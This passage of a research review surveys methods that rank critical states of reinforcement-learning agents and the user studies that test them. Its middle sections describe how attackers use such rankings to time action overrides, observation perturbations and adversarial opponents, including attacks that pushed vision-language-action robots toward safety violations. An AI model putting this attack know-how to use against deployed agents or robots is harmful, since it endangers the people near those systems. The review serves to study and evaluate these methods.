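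A few large effects among many tiny ones would produce this pattern, since the tiny ones would be ranked in a more or less random order. Someone who only wants the top of the list could tolerate that, but even with this many replays, only 3 of the 172 effects in the second round were clearly different from zero. This problem affects the fidelity tests on games less when they compare methods, because they average over hundreds of episodes. A single replay of one episode is very weak evidence of whether a particular step was critical.

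Zhang also tried to rescue 30 failed runs by changing one action. At the step where the agent was least confident, switching to the alternative that worked best in the first round raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action. Choosing the step by confidence was only 3.33 points better than choosing it at random (uncertainty range about −2 to 13). Most of the gain may therefore have come from finding a better action, which was often possible at a random step too.

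## Do people judge an agent better after seeing its critical states?

A ranking of states can pass every fidelity test and still not help a person decide whether to trust the agent. Researchers have therefore shown people an agent's critical states and then given them a task, such as picking the better of two agents or saying when they would take over from one. In most of these studies, which date from 2018 to 2025, people who saw critical states did better than people who saw random or typical moments. People's confidence and their preferred explanation were poor guides to how well they judged the agents.

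### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. In a first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each person compared all three pairs of agents using each of three kinds of summary, made from HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips or clips of the start of play.

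The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people chose correctly 70 per cent of the time with random clips, for example, they would do so about 85 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. When each pair of agents was analysed separately, the difference between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips was significant only for the 400-episode agent against the 2,000-episode one. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents are hard to tell apart whichever clips people see, while the best and the worst are easy to tell apart even with random clips.

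Clips of the start of play did far worse, and HIGHLIGHTS improved the odds of a correct judgment twelvefold over them. The clips misled people most about the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest pair to compare, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. So the most natural way to check an agent, watching it from the beginning until you run out of time, can mislead you.

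A second experiment with 48 people tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips. The odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS, but there was no significant difference for the other pairs. Many participants justified their choice with a clip in which a ghost caught the 200-episode agent. They were right about the agent, but one capture is weak evidence, since the 400-episode agent presumably gets caught too.

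The HIGHLIGHTS clips came from only one summary of each of three agents, while the random clips could vary from person to person. Recruiting more people would have made the results for those three summaries more precise, but it would not have shown whether the method works for other agents.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) provides some of that evidence. Participants watched clips of Pac-Man agents that had learned from the pixels of the Atari game, and had to pick the better of two agents and describe an agent's strategy. The clips showed either important states, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, or states the agent was likely to visit. Each kind came with or without saliency maps, which are heat maps of the screen.

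The choice of states had a strong effect. People who saw important states did better on both tasks and were more satisfied with the explanation. Adding heat maps made no significant difference in most cases, although some evidence suggested they helped people work out what information an agent relied on. That makes sense, because knowing what an agent relies on is different from knowing which of two agents is more skilled.

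*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaces the heat maps with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected return into parts such as safety and speed. These parts are built into the model the agent uses to decide, whereas heat maps are computed after training. Two user studies found significant benefits from both the policy summaries and the decomposition.

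### Deciding when to take over

Supervising a self-driving car is harder than choosing between two agents, because the supervisor must know which situations that car can't handle. Huang and colleagues hoped that critical states would help. A supervisor who has seen the car treat a situation as critical and act correctly can leave it alone there, but should take control in a critical situation that the car doesn't seem to treat as one.

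Their Pong study tested which errors people notice. They divided 72 participants into six groups and created the sets of critical states by hand, so that each set contained at most one error. One group saw a correct set. Other groups saw a set that lacked a critical state, included a state that wasn't critical, or showed the paddle making the wrong move in a critical state. The last group saw no states and only read that the agent wins 95 per cent of the time.

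People who saw a wrong move trusted the agent less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. These differences were highly significant. Leaving out a critical state or adding a superfluous one did not significantly change any of the three ratings. However, each group had only about a dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and people in these two groups did tend to take over slightly more often.

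A missing state is also harder to notice than a wrong move, because the viewer has to think of it unprompted. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that has not learned that stopping at a red light is critical. A viewer who sees ten pictures without a red light can't tell whether the car has this fault or a red light ranked just below the ten states shown. This is a serious limitation, because supervisors most need to catch agents that don't recognize dangerous situations.

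Participants also tended to take over when the stakes were high, whether or not the agent needed help. Almost half of those who saw the correct set would have taken control in a critical position, even though they had seen the agent make the right move in a similar one.

In the driving study, sixty people in three groups each judged two real policies for steering a simulated car along a highway. The better policy crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640. One group saw ten critical states of each policy, another saw a minute of driving, and the third saw randomly chosen states. All participants then rated how likely they were to take control in further traffic scenes.

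Of the three groups, only the one that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The result is encouraging because the two policies had such similar crash rates. The worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle, and its critical states were on average simpler scenes, so people may have noticed this difference.

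However, people who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other groups. Huang and colleagues count this in the method's favour, as evidence that it builds trust as well as calibrating it. But this is an improvement only if the other groups were intervening too much. We can't tell whether they were, because participants rated still scenes and never drove, so nobody measured whether taking over would have prevented a crash. Some crashes were unavoidable anyway, since the car could steer but not brake. The participants ranked the two policies correctly, but they may have trusted both too much.

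Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed summaries specifically for this decision. They assume that taking over has a cost, so that a supervisor who intervenes constantly makes the agent pointless. Instead of looking for large value gaps, they score a summary by how well a simple model can learn to imitate the agent from it:

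1. A classifier trains on the states and actions in a candidate summary.
2. It then predicts the agent's actions in episodes it has not seen.
3. The more probability it gives to the actions the agent really took, the higher the summary's score.
4. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best summaries and recombines their episodes, searches for a high-scoring one.

They tested this with an agent that had a known fault. It drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only slow down. After watching a summary of five episodes, participants saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Among 160 people, those who had watched a high-scoring summary did significantly better than those who had watched a low-scoring one (p = 0.02), and were more likely to recognise that the agent needed help in the left lane.

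This shows that the choice of episodes affects people's decisions about taking over. No group saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary, so the study didn't test whether imitation is a better criterion than criticality. The comparison also favors the method, because a low-scoring summary is uninformative by the method's own measure.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Two good agents will probably rate the same states as important and act correctly in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) therefore selects states in which the two agents would choose different actions.

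One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm checks what the other agent would do in the same state. If the actions differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps while the algorithm records where it ends up. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement and the leader continues. Afterwards, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game come up.

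This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial, like overtaking a car on the left instead of the right. Amitai and Amir rank them by comparing the states that the two agents reach a few steps later:

importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L is the state the leader reaches, s_D is the state the other agent reaches, and V is the sum of both agents' valuations, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the agents value the leader's state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other state at 0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1.0.

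The formula picks out disagreements in which both agents value the same end state more highly. If each agent values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, each end state's values sum to 1.2 and the importance is zero. Yet this disagreement is more fundamental, because the agents have different priorities. The score is therefore better for comparing agents' skill than their priorities.

In the first experiment, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements identified the better agent in all three pairs significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

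Part of the difference was due to a single clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the best agent, which happened to show the frog leaping back and forth between logs. Participants described the agent as indecisive. The presentation may also have contributed, because the disagreement videos showed both agents on the same screen, starting from the same position, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched two separate videos of unrelated moments. A fairer test of the choice of states would show both agents side by side in HIGHLIGHTS's states as well.

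In the second experiment, 45 people judged the priorities of agents driving on a highway, such as whether an agent prioritized speed or keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries helped significantly in only one of the two comparisons, and that was mostly due to another unlucky selection of clips. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of an agent trained to keep its distance showed it only in the bottom lane, so it looked like the agent trained to prefer that lane. In the other comparison, disagreement summaries did slightly worse on one question, again because some clips were unrepresentative.

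*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) extends the idea to robots whose actions vary continuously. Two such robots almost never choose exactly the same action, so the paper measures how much their behaviour differs instead of checking whether they disagree.

### The explanation people like best

Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend, the penalty shoot-out between simulated robots, in which StateMask and three other methods had marked the critical steps. The participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask received 71 per cent of the votes when the agent was nearly optimal and 59 per cent when it was weaker, both well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

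Cheng and colleagues' survey measured agreement with what people already believed. It didn't test whether anyone understood the agent, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that StateMask is better at helping people understand an agent. People's beliefs can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues' participants counted only last-moment positions in Pong as critical, so a method that always marked the final moments might do well in such a survey. The StateMask survey also used a convenience sample, and 29 per cent of its participants were experts in explaining reinforcement learning agents or had published on the subject.

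The clearest example of a mismatch between preference and performance comes from a study of written summaries. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) introduces SySLLM, which uses a language model to describe an agent's behaviour. Rules first turn each observation and action into a sentence, such as one listing what the agent is carrying and what is in front of it. For small grid worlds, GPT-4 Turbo is then given 50 episodes in this form and writes a summary of the agent's habits. Because its summaries vary, SySLLM generates ten and selects one that is moderately similar to the rest, to balance general statements with specific details.

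Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people, of whom 192 passed their checks. The study used three agents in a grid world where the task is to find a key and unlock a door. One agent was competent, one could see only a small area around itself, and one acted at random. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated both a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video. Of the participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the text. The text also received higher ratings for clarity, accuracy and usefulness.

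Participants then had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. Half worked from written summaries and half from HIGHLIGHTS clips. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, though, the text group was significantly more confident.

The text may appeal to people partly because they trust its explanations too much. One participant had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and was pleased that "the summary explains why". But the language model receives only a record of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gives is an inference about a network it cannot access. People who watch a video also have to guess the agent's reasons, but they probably know that they are guessing.

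SySLLM's descriptions were mostly accurate. Graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's text covered 84 per cent of the students' points, and the students judged 84 per cent of its points to be correct, with partial matches counting as half in both cases. None of them confirmed its statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path". Newer language models would probably make fewer such errors, but someone who has watched two minutes of video can't always tell whether a statement about 50 episodes is true.

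Explanations can also improve people's judgments without making them more confident or satisfied, so asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them. Amitai and Amir's participants compared Frogger agents much better when they saw the agents' disagreements than when they saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, but they were no more confident or satisfied. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, yet felt equally confident with both. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

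### What the highlights leave out

A summary of critical states leaves out routine errors by design. Suppose an agent makes one blunder per episode that loses 2 points, and takes a slightly inefficient action in 300 ordinary states, losing 0.01 points each time. If the losses add up, the small errors lose 3 points in total, more than the blunder. HIGHLIGHTS would never show them, because the value gap in each of those states is tiny. Someone choosing a delivery robot might care more about its routine errors than about how it acts in rare emergencies.

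A method that draws on whole episodes can catch some of these faults. SySLLM's summary of an agent that dodges moving balls mentions that it sometimes turns unnecessarily when the balls are close together, and its summary of the random agent mentions repeated opening and closing of doors. Showing typical moments alongside critical ones is a simpler remedy, although Huber and colleagues' results suggest that typical moments are a poor replacement for critical ones.

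A summary can also lead people to give too much weight to a rare event. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues showed people a summary of an agent and asked them to pick out that agent from several others. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to choose an agent that collided, even if its speed and lane changes differed from those in the summary. Collisions happen in critical states, so selecting those states for a summary makes this mistake more likely. Amir and Amir propose telling viewers how often each situation occurs, which would at least let them discount the rare ones.

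Selecting clips can't help with situations that the recordings don't contain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, always starting from the same room. It usually failed when it started elsewhere. Participants watched ten clips of the agent starting from the familiar room. They then saw it start in an unfamiliar one and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded.

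In a study by Frost and colleagues, people who had seen critical states, identified by low entropy, answered correctly 15 per cent of the time, and people who had seen random clips did so 4 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Each group had only ten people, but scores this far below chance suggest that the clips misled them. All the clips showed a competent agent, and none showed the room where it would fail.

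Frost and colleagues tried to fix this by changing what the agent experiences before recording it. A second policy takes over partway through an episode, steers the agent to an unfamiliar place and hands back control, and the clip shows what the agent does from there. People who saw these clips were right 36 per cent of the time, significantly better than the other groups but barely above chance. When a larger number of participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed or fail, accuracy was between 63 and 69 per cent, with no significant differences between the types of clip. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will probably do well everywhere.

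## How do attackers use the same rankings?

An attacker who can interfere with an agent only a few times in an episode needs to know when a wrong action would do the most damage. Researchers have tested rankings for this purpose in games and simulators since 2017. Random actions at the highest-ranked steps can make an agent that nearly always wins lose nearly every time. Attackers who can only play against the agent have gained much less from knowing its critical states.

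### What the attacker is able to do

The strongest attackers in these experiments replace the agent's chosen move with a random one before it reaches the game. Guo and colleagues tested EDGE's ranking this way, and Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask's.

Other attackers change what the agent observes so that it picks a bad action. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual assumptions, under which the attacker adds a disturbance δ_t to the observed state at each step to minimize the agent's total reward. The attacker keeps the disturbance small (‖δ_t‖₂ ≤ ε) so that it is hard to notice. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has full access to the policy. The paper argues that an attacker can typically also see the agent's states, actions and rewards, and calls this setup "common and easily satisfied in the real world".

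*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that intercepting an agent's inputs before it acts is impractical in many applications. How practical it is probably depends on the system. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ANNIE* that many robots send their camera images to a remote server for processing, which exposes the images to tampering along the way. Images are harder to intercept in a car that processes them on board.

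An attacker with the least access can only take part in the task, as an opponent or as another car on the road, but that can be enough to make the agent fail. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one robot tries to run past another, Guo and colleagues studied a blocker that had learned to fall over on purpose, because seeing it fall made the runner fall too. Guo and colleagues used their ranking to decide when to hide the blocker from the runner's view.

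### What each ranking requires

To compute a value gap, an attacker needs the agent's action values, which usually means access to its networks. StateMask doesn't require that access, but the attacker must be able to see the agent's observations, query its policy for actions, and override those actions in a simulator. EDGE requires only recordings of states, actions and results, so an attacker who can watch enough of an agent's games could build an EDGE ranking without interacting with the agent.

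To use a value gap or a mask network during an attack, the attacker has to see the current state and score it before the agent's action takes effect. The top 10 per cent of steps can't be identified until the episode is over, so the attacker must also set a threshold in advance or rely on step numbers from earlier episodes. EDGE's constant weights rank the step numbers the same way in every episode, which is a drawback in an explanation but means an attacker only has to count steps.

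### Waiting for a strong preference

Timed attacks predate EDGE and StateMask. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) altered the screens that agents saw in five Atari games, but only when the gap between the most and least preferred actions, max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s), reached a threshold. If an agent had action values, they first converted these into probabilities. The gap suits this attack because each alteration was designed to make the agent take its least preferred action. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. They didn't compare this with attacking a random quarter of the steps, so the result doesn't show how much the timing helped. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* later criticised such rules of thumb for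 lacking theoretical principles, and proposed a method for tasks with continuous actions.

### Thirty steps from 2,000 wins

Guo and colleagues tested whether a ranking learned from past episodes would help an attacker in new ones. They used EDGE, which ranks steps by their weights in a model that predicts the result, to explain 2,000 episodes that the agent had won, and picked the 30 steps that were most often critical. They then ran 500 new episodes, forcing the agent to act at random at those 30 steps. They did all of this three times with different random seeds.

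Choosing from won episodes makes sense for an attacker because an agent that won probably did so by making good moves, and a random action is more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. The attack is also harder than the fidelity test because it is tested on new episodes, while the fidelity test disturbs the same episode that the method has just explained. The list of steps is useful only if, for example, step 60 of a new game roughly resembles step 60 of the old ones.

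The agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points in Pong, 35 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 43 in Kick-And-Defend. The attack interfered with a substantial share of each Pong game, since episodes had at most 200 steps and 30 steps are at least 15 per cent of that. The ranking still mattered, because the steps chosen by four other methods lowered the win rate by only 20 to 30 points.

In the other two games, the methods are hard to tell apart. All five rankings cut the runner's win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by between 29 and 35 points. EDGE was ahead of the network with attention by about 1 point, but the attention network's result had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points over the three repeats. In Kick-And-Defend, the two were about 2 points apart, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points. RUDDER and the rationale network did much worse there, so the choice of ranking made some difference.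 But these results don't show that EDGE is a better guide for an attacker than attention.

### A smaller budget

Cheng and colleagues followed the same approach but limited the attack to 10 per cent of the steps for every method. With StateMask's ranking, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points in Pong, 83 in StarCraft II, 36 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 35 in Connect 4 and 30 in DouDizhu. The Pong agent normally won about 91 per cent of its points, so under attack it won only about 6 per cent.

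StateMask's lead was largest in the board game Breakthrough, where the agent lost 89 points under attacks that used its ranking and at most 19 under attacks that used any other. A few scattered bad moves can lose a board game, and StateMask's trained mask network seems to have found critical moments that the other methods missed.

The Pong results also show how a poor ranking wastes an attacker's budget. Value-max ranks states by how well the agent is doing instead of by how much its choice matters. With this ranking, attacking 10 per cent of the steps lowered the win rate by 0.4 points, 20 per cent by 7 points and 30 per cent by 70 points. This is probably because the agent is doing best just after a good shot, when the ball is flying away and the agent's movements matter least. The attacker needs a larger budget to reach the steps where the agent has to hit the ball.

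When the attacker overrode the agent's actions at 30 per cent of the steps, the choice of ranking made little difference in several games. All four methods lowered the win rate by 97 points in StarCraft II, and three of the four lowered it by 62 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Kick-And-Defend, value-max lowered it by 74.3 points and StateMask by 74.1.

Even at 10 per cent, some of the differences are small compared with the noise. In StarCraft II, the agent lost between 70 and 77 points with the other three rankings, compared with 83 with StateMask, but two of the three had standard deviations of about 14 over three repeats. In Kick-And-Defend, StateMask and the lazy-gap formula were 0.04 points apart.

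Neither set of results includes an attack at random times. This is a serious omission, because a random action can be harmful whenever it comes. The StarCraft II agent chooses from 165 actions, most of which are presumably bad at any given moment. If it also lost 65 points when attacked at random times, most of the 83-point fall would be due to the random commands themselves rather than to StateMask's ability to find the right moments.

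### The same method, 35 points or 3

EDGE did far worse in the later comparison than in its own paper. The table gives the fall in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE, own paper (30 steps) | EDGE, StateMask paper (10% of steps) | EDGE, StateMask paper (30% of steps) | StateMask (10% of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 65 | 63 | 71 | 85 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
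| Kick-And-Defend | 43 | 10 | 37 | 28 |

A careless reimplementation is an unlikely explanation, because the comparison used EDGE's published code and three of the four people who wrote the EDGE paper also worked on StateMask.

The budget may explain much of the difference in Kick-And-Defend, where EDGE came close to its original result once it had 30 per cent of the steps. It explains less in You-Shall-Not-Pass, unless 30 steps are well over 30 per cent of an episode there, which is possible. In the EDGE paper, all five rankings did similar damage in this game, as one would expect if 30 random actions were enough to knock over a running robot almost regardless of when they came.

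The explanation model itself may also have been different. Several sets of weights can predict the results of an agent's games equally well, and training EDGE again might produce a different set. If so, an attacker who trained EDGE once could get a good list of steps or a nearly useless one, and couldn't tell which from the model's predictions.

The number of steps, how they are chosen and perhaps one unlucky training run seem to affect the result as much as the method does, so neither the figures of 35 points for EDGE and 36 for StateMask nor those of 3 and 36 reliably show how the two methods compare.

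### A mask trained to do harm

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* introduces ARCS, a method for training an opponent that makes a target agent fail. The target agent's policy stays fixed. To find the critical states, ARCS trains a mask network like StateMask's, but with a different aim:

minimise η(masked agent), subject to C₂ ≤ N ≤ C₁

where η is the target agent's expected return, N is the number of states in which it acts at random, and C₂ and C₁ are limits on that number. Unlike StateMask, ARCS looks directly for a limited number of states where random actions do the most damage.

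This aim suits an attacker better. Replacing a blunder with a random action would help the target agent, so ARCS's objective discourages its mask from randomising blunders. In the earlier example, where an excellent move in state X and a blunder in state Y could cancel out under StateMask, ARCS would randomise only the move in X.

Training is also simpler, because the return only has to go in one direction. ARCS minimises

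M(new mask) = L(new mask) + C × (largest KL divergence between the old and new masks)

where L is the same kind of estimate of the new masked return that StateMask uses, and C is a constant. M is never lower than the true return with the new mask. If the mask doesn't change, M equals the current return. Any new mask that brings M below the current return must therefore lower the true return as well. As with StateMask, the program uses PPO's clipped updates, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

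The opponent learns in two stages. In the first, the language model GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, and an opponent trains briefly with each. GPT-4o then picks the one that worked best and writes new candidates based on it. After four rounds, the opponent trains with the best reward function. In a sumo match between humanoid robots, for example, this function included bonuses for unbalancing the other robot and penalties for tilting.

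In the second stage, the opponent receives an additional reward in the states that the mask marks as critical. This reward is the change in the target agent's next action minus the change in its next observation, estimated with two prediction networks. The opponent thus learns to look for small changes in the target agent's observation that lead to large changes in its action.

### Overriding the agent and playing against it

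The researchers tested the mask by overriding the target agent's actions in the states the mask selected and in an equal number of random states. The random states provide a baseline that the EDGE and StateMask attacks lack. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often the trained opponent succeeded before and after the second stage. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Failures, no overriding | Failures, random states | Failures, critical states | Opponent's success, before | Opponent's success, after |
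|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 65 | 68 | 88 | 60 | 65 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52 | 57 | 79 | 80 | 85 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 48 | 51 | 83 | 87 | 91 |
| Highway, merging | 43 | 47 | 72 | 53 | 60 |
| Highway, exit | 39 | 45 | 70 | 51 | 55 |
| Highway, cut-in | 41 | 46 | 68 | 51 | 54 |

Random actions at random times raised the failure rate by only 3 to 6 points. The same number of random actions at critical states raised it by another 20 to 32 points. This is evidence that the failure rate depends on when the random actions occur, not just on their being random.

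The opponent gained far less from the same mask, which raised its success rate by 3 to 7 points. Opponents trained by two older methods gained 4 to 8 points when given the critical-state reward. Some opponents in the robot games already won most of the time and had little room to improve, but the highway opponents had plenty of room and still gained no more than 7 points.

Even these small gains may overstate the value of knowing the critical states. The table compares an opponent before and after further training, and part of the improvement could come from the training itself. A fairer comparison would give another opponent the same amount of training, with the extra reward in randomly chosen states. The reward functions written by GPT-4o seem to have been more useful, since opponents trained with them beat the better of the two older methods by 6 to 18 points before the mask was used.

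The two kinds of attack probably differ so much because a ranking shows where a mistake would do the most damage, but not where the agent is likely to make one. An attacker who can override actions needs to know only where a mistake would do damage, because the override forces a bad or random action, whereas an opponent has to provoke the mistake.

Suppose a mistake in state A lowers the target agent's return by 1 point, but the agent is so reliable there that an opponent can raise the chance of a mistake by only 2 percentage points. A mistake in state B lowers the return by 0.2 points, but the opponent can raise its chance by 30 percentage points. The opponent lowers the expected return by 0.02 points if it targets A and by 0.06 if it targets B, so it should choose B even though B ranks lower. An attacker that can force the mistake by overriding the agent's action should choose A.

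Training may well produce many states like A, since an agent gains the most by learning to act correctly where mistakes are very harmful. In the CartPole experiment by Pouget and colleagues, even a poorly trained agent chose the same action as a good one more often in the top-ranked states than elsewhere. To address this, ARCS rewards the opponent for changes in the target agent's actions, but only in states the mask has picked for how harmful a mistake there would be.

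### How realistic are these attacks?

Someone who can override a robot's commands effectively controls it. They could send harmful commands instead of random ones, and would need a ranking mainly if their access were brief or they wanted to avoid detection. The large falls in Pong and StarCraft II are therefore weak evidence about what a real attacker would achieve. They are more informative about accidents, because a momentary loss of a robot's control signal is similar to a few random actions. Developers would want to know when such a loss is most dangerous.

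Playing as an opponent is a much more plausible attack, particularly against agents that play games online or share the road with other drivers. But the attacker in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* has more access than an ordinary opponent, because it sees the target agent's observations as well as its own. It can't change the target agent's actions during the game, but training the mask involves replacing those actions repeatedly, so the attacker needs a copy of the target agent, or a very good imitation, to practise on. Getting one is realistic if anyone can download the agent, but much less so if the agent runs only on its owner's computers.

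Attacks on observations are also harder without access to the target. When Huang, Wang and colleagues used a substitute model instead of the target to prepare their attack, its success rate against one robot controller dropped from 50 to 10 per cent.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Much recent work on attacks concerns vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Huang, Wang and colleagues attacked two of these models in simulated tasks such as cutting an apple. They tried to make the robot arm break a safety rule, for example by bringing a tool too close to a person, rather than fail at the task.

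In one of these tasks, they compared different timings. Altering every camera frame always succeeded, while altering every second or third frame succeeded less often. A version that adapted its timing altered about one frame in three and still always succeeded, by interfering often at the beginning of the movement and rarely towards the end. This is promising for timed attacks, but it comes from a single task with 20 test runs. They also got a real arm holding a knife to move towards a person in 4 out of 10 trials. That demonstration did not test timing, because they altered every frame and calculated the movements from recordings before replaying them on the robot.

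*SilentDrift* (2026), by contrast, found that robots run by such models are most vulnerable in the final approach to an object, when a small error is enough to make them fail. The two results are compatible because the attacks have different aims. Sending an arm somewhere it should never go takes many steps in the wrong direction, so the early frames matter more for that attack. A ranking based on the agent's return can therefore mislead an attacker, or a developer worried about safety, if the return only measures whether the robot finishes its task.

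Some attackers don't need to time their attacks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a single textured ball, 3 centimetres across, that lowered the success rates of several vision-language-action models by 31 to 40 per cent on average. An object like this can stay in view for the whole episode, so it is present at the critical moments even if the attacker doesn't know when they occur. Success rates fell most on tasks that demand precision, with a drop of 70 per cent on one of them.

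A brief attack has to do damage that lasts after it stops. According to *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), most tests on these robots keep the disturbance in place throughout the episode or measure only how far the robot's actions deviate during the disturbance. Such tests can't show whether the robot would recover from a short attack. The game experiments that override the agent's actions do test recovery, because the agent regains control after each random action and can try to repair the harm.

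It may be difficult to find the right moments to attack from the robot's own preferences. *Learn Where Outcomes Diverge* (2026), a paper on making training more efficient, reports that a robot's successful and failed runs at a given task look nearly identical except at a few decision points. Timing should help an attacker in such a task. But the entropy of the robot's actions matched those points only weakly, which suggests that Lin and colleagues' method, based on how strongly the agent prefers one action, might often miss them.

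An attacker can avoid the problem by learning directly when to attack, or by ignoring timing. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes attacks on every nth frame because a real attacker may lack the computing power or access to alter every frame. Attacks at fixed intervals need no ranking, but they alter many frames that don't matter.

*STA* (2026) trains a network to attack driving policies that use several sensors. The network has a strict attack budget and decides when to attack and which sensor to target. Each training episode stops once the budget runs out, because the network would learn little about timing from the rest of the drive. It does much the same job as ARCS's mask, but it carries out the attack itself, so it doesn't need to rank the states first. The car's developers could still use its choices as a ranking, since those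 choices show when the driving policy is easiest to disrupt and which sensor it depends on at that moment.

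## Can an agent be repaired at its critical states?

A developer who knows which moments decided an agent's lost episodes can try to change what the agent does at those moments. Published repairs range from overriding a few actions to retraining the whole policy. In games, most raised the agent's win rate by no more than three percentage points. RICE, which retrains an agent from a mixture of critical and ordinary starting states, achieved larger gains in driving and computer security. In two simulators, ranking moments by importance also helped researchers trace the fault to the reward function.

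### A table of moves that once won

Guo and colleagues leave the policy network unchanged and give the agent a list of exceptions. They collect episodes that the agent lost, rank the steps with EDGE and search for better actions by trial and error:

1. The simulator replays a lost episode up to the five consecutive steps that rank highest.
2. The agent acts at random during those five steps, and its own policy then plays on.
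3. If the episode now ends in a win, the five states and the random actions go into a look-up table.
4. Each lost episode gets ten such attempts.
5. In new games, the agent takes the action from the table whenever it meets one of the stored states, and follows its policy otherwise.

In games with continuous states, where no state repeats exactly, two states count as the same if they differ by less than 0.0001 in total.

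Over 500 games, this patch raised the agent's win rate by 2.8 points in Pong, 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.2 in Kick-And-Defend. Patches based on other rankings mostly helped less. In Pong, three of these four other patches lowered the win rate, but only the 3.7-point drop with the rationale network was clearly larger than the noise.

A patch can do harm because one win doesn't prove that the random actions were better. Suppose the agent would win 20 per cent of replays from some point whatever it did during the five steps. The chance of at least one win in ten attempts is then 89 per cent, so the table would fill up with actions that happened to precede a win. The agent may also pass through the same states in games it was going to win, and the table would then override a good move. Replaying the original actions equally often, as *ReplayRCA* does, would filter out many of these entries.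 Guo and colleagues suggest the milder remedy of following the table only some of the time.

When Cheng and colleagues tried the same kind of patch for the StateMask paper, it barely changed win rates. The win rate in Kick-And-Defend didn't change with any of four rankings, and in You-Shall-Not-Pass it rose by between 0 and 0.75 points. EDGE's ranking produced no gain in You-Shall-Not-Pass, although it had produced a gain of 2.9 points there in the original paper. A change of exactly zero in three sets of 500 games suggests that the agent rarely or never met a state in the table.

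Yu and colleagues check whether a change helps before they make it. A random action had improved the outcome in only two of the five states that AIRS selected most often in the blockchain task, so they patched only those two, replacing the agent's action with a different, random one. The average reward rose by 0.301, less than the sum of the two separate gains, 0.458. Yu and colleagues recommend this approach only for tasks with few possible actions, where a random search has a reasonable chance of finding a good one.

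*RetraQ* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that learned by imitating demonstrations. It stores the average joint positions of four "fork states" and adjusts the robot's action only when the joints are close to one of them. A separately trained network guides the adjustment. At one fork state, this network was slightly worse than guessing at telling good actions from bad ones, and the robot received no corrections there. EDGE's table has no such check.

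### Restarting from the decisive moment

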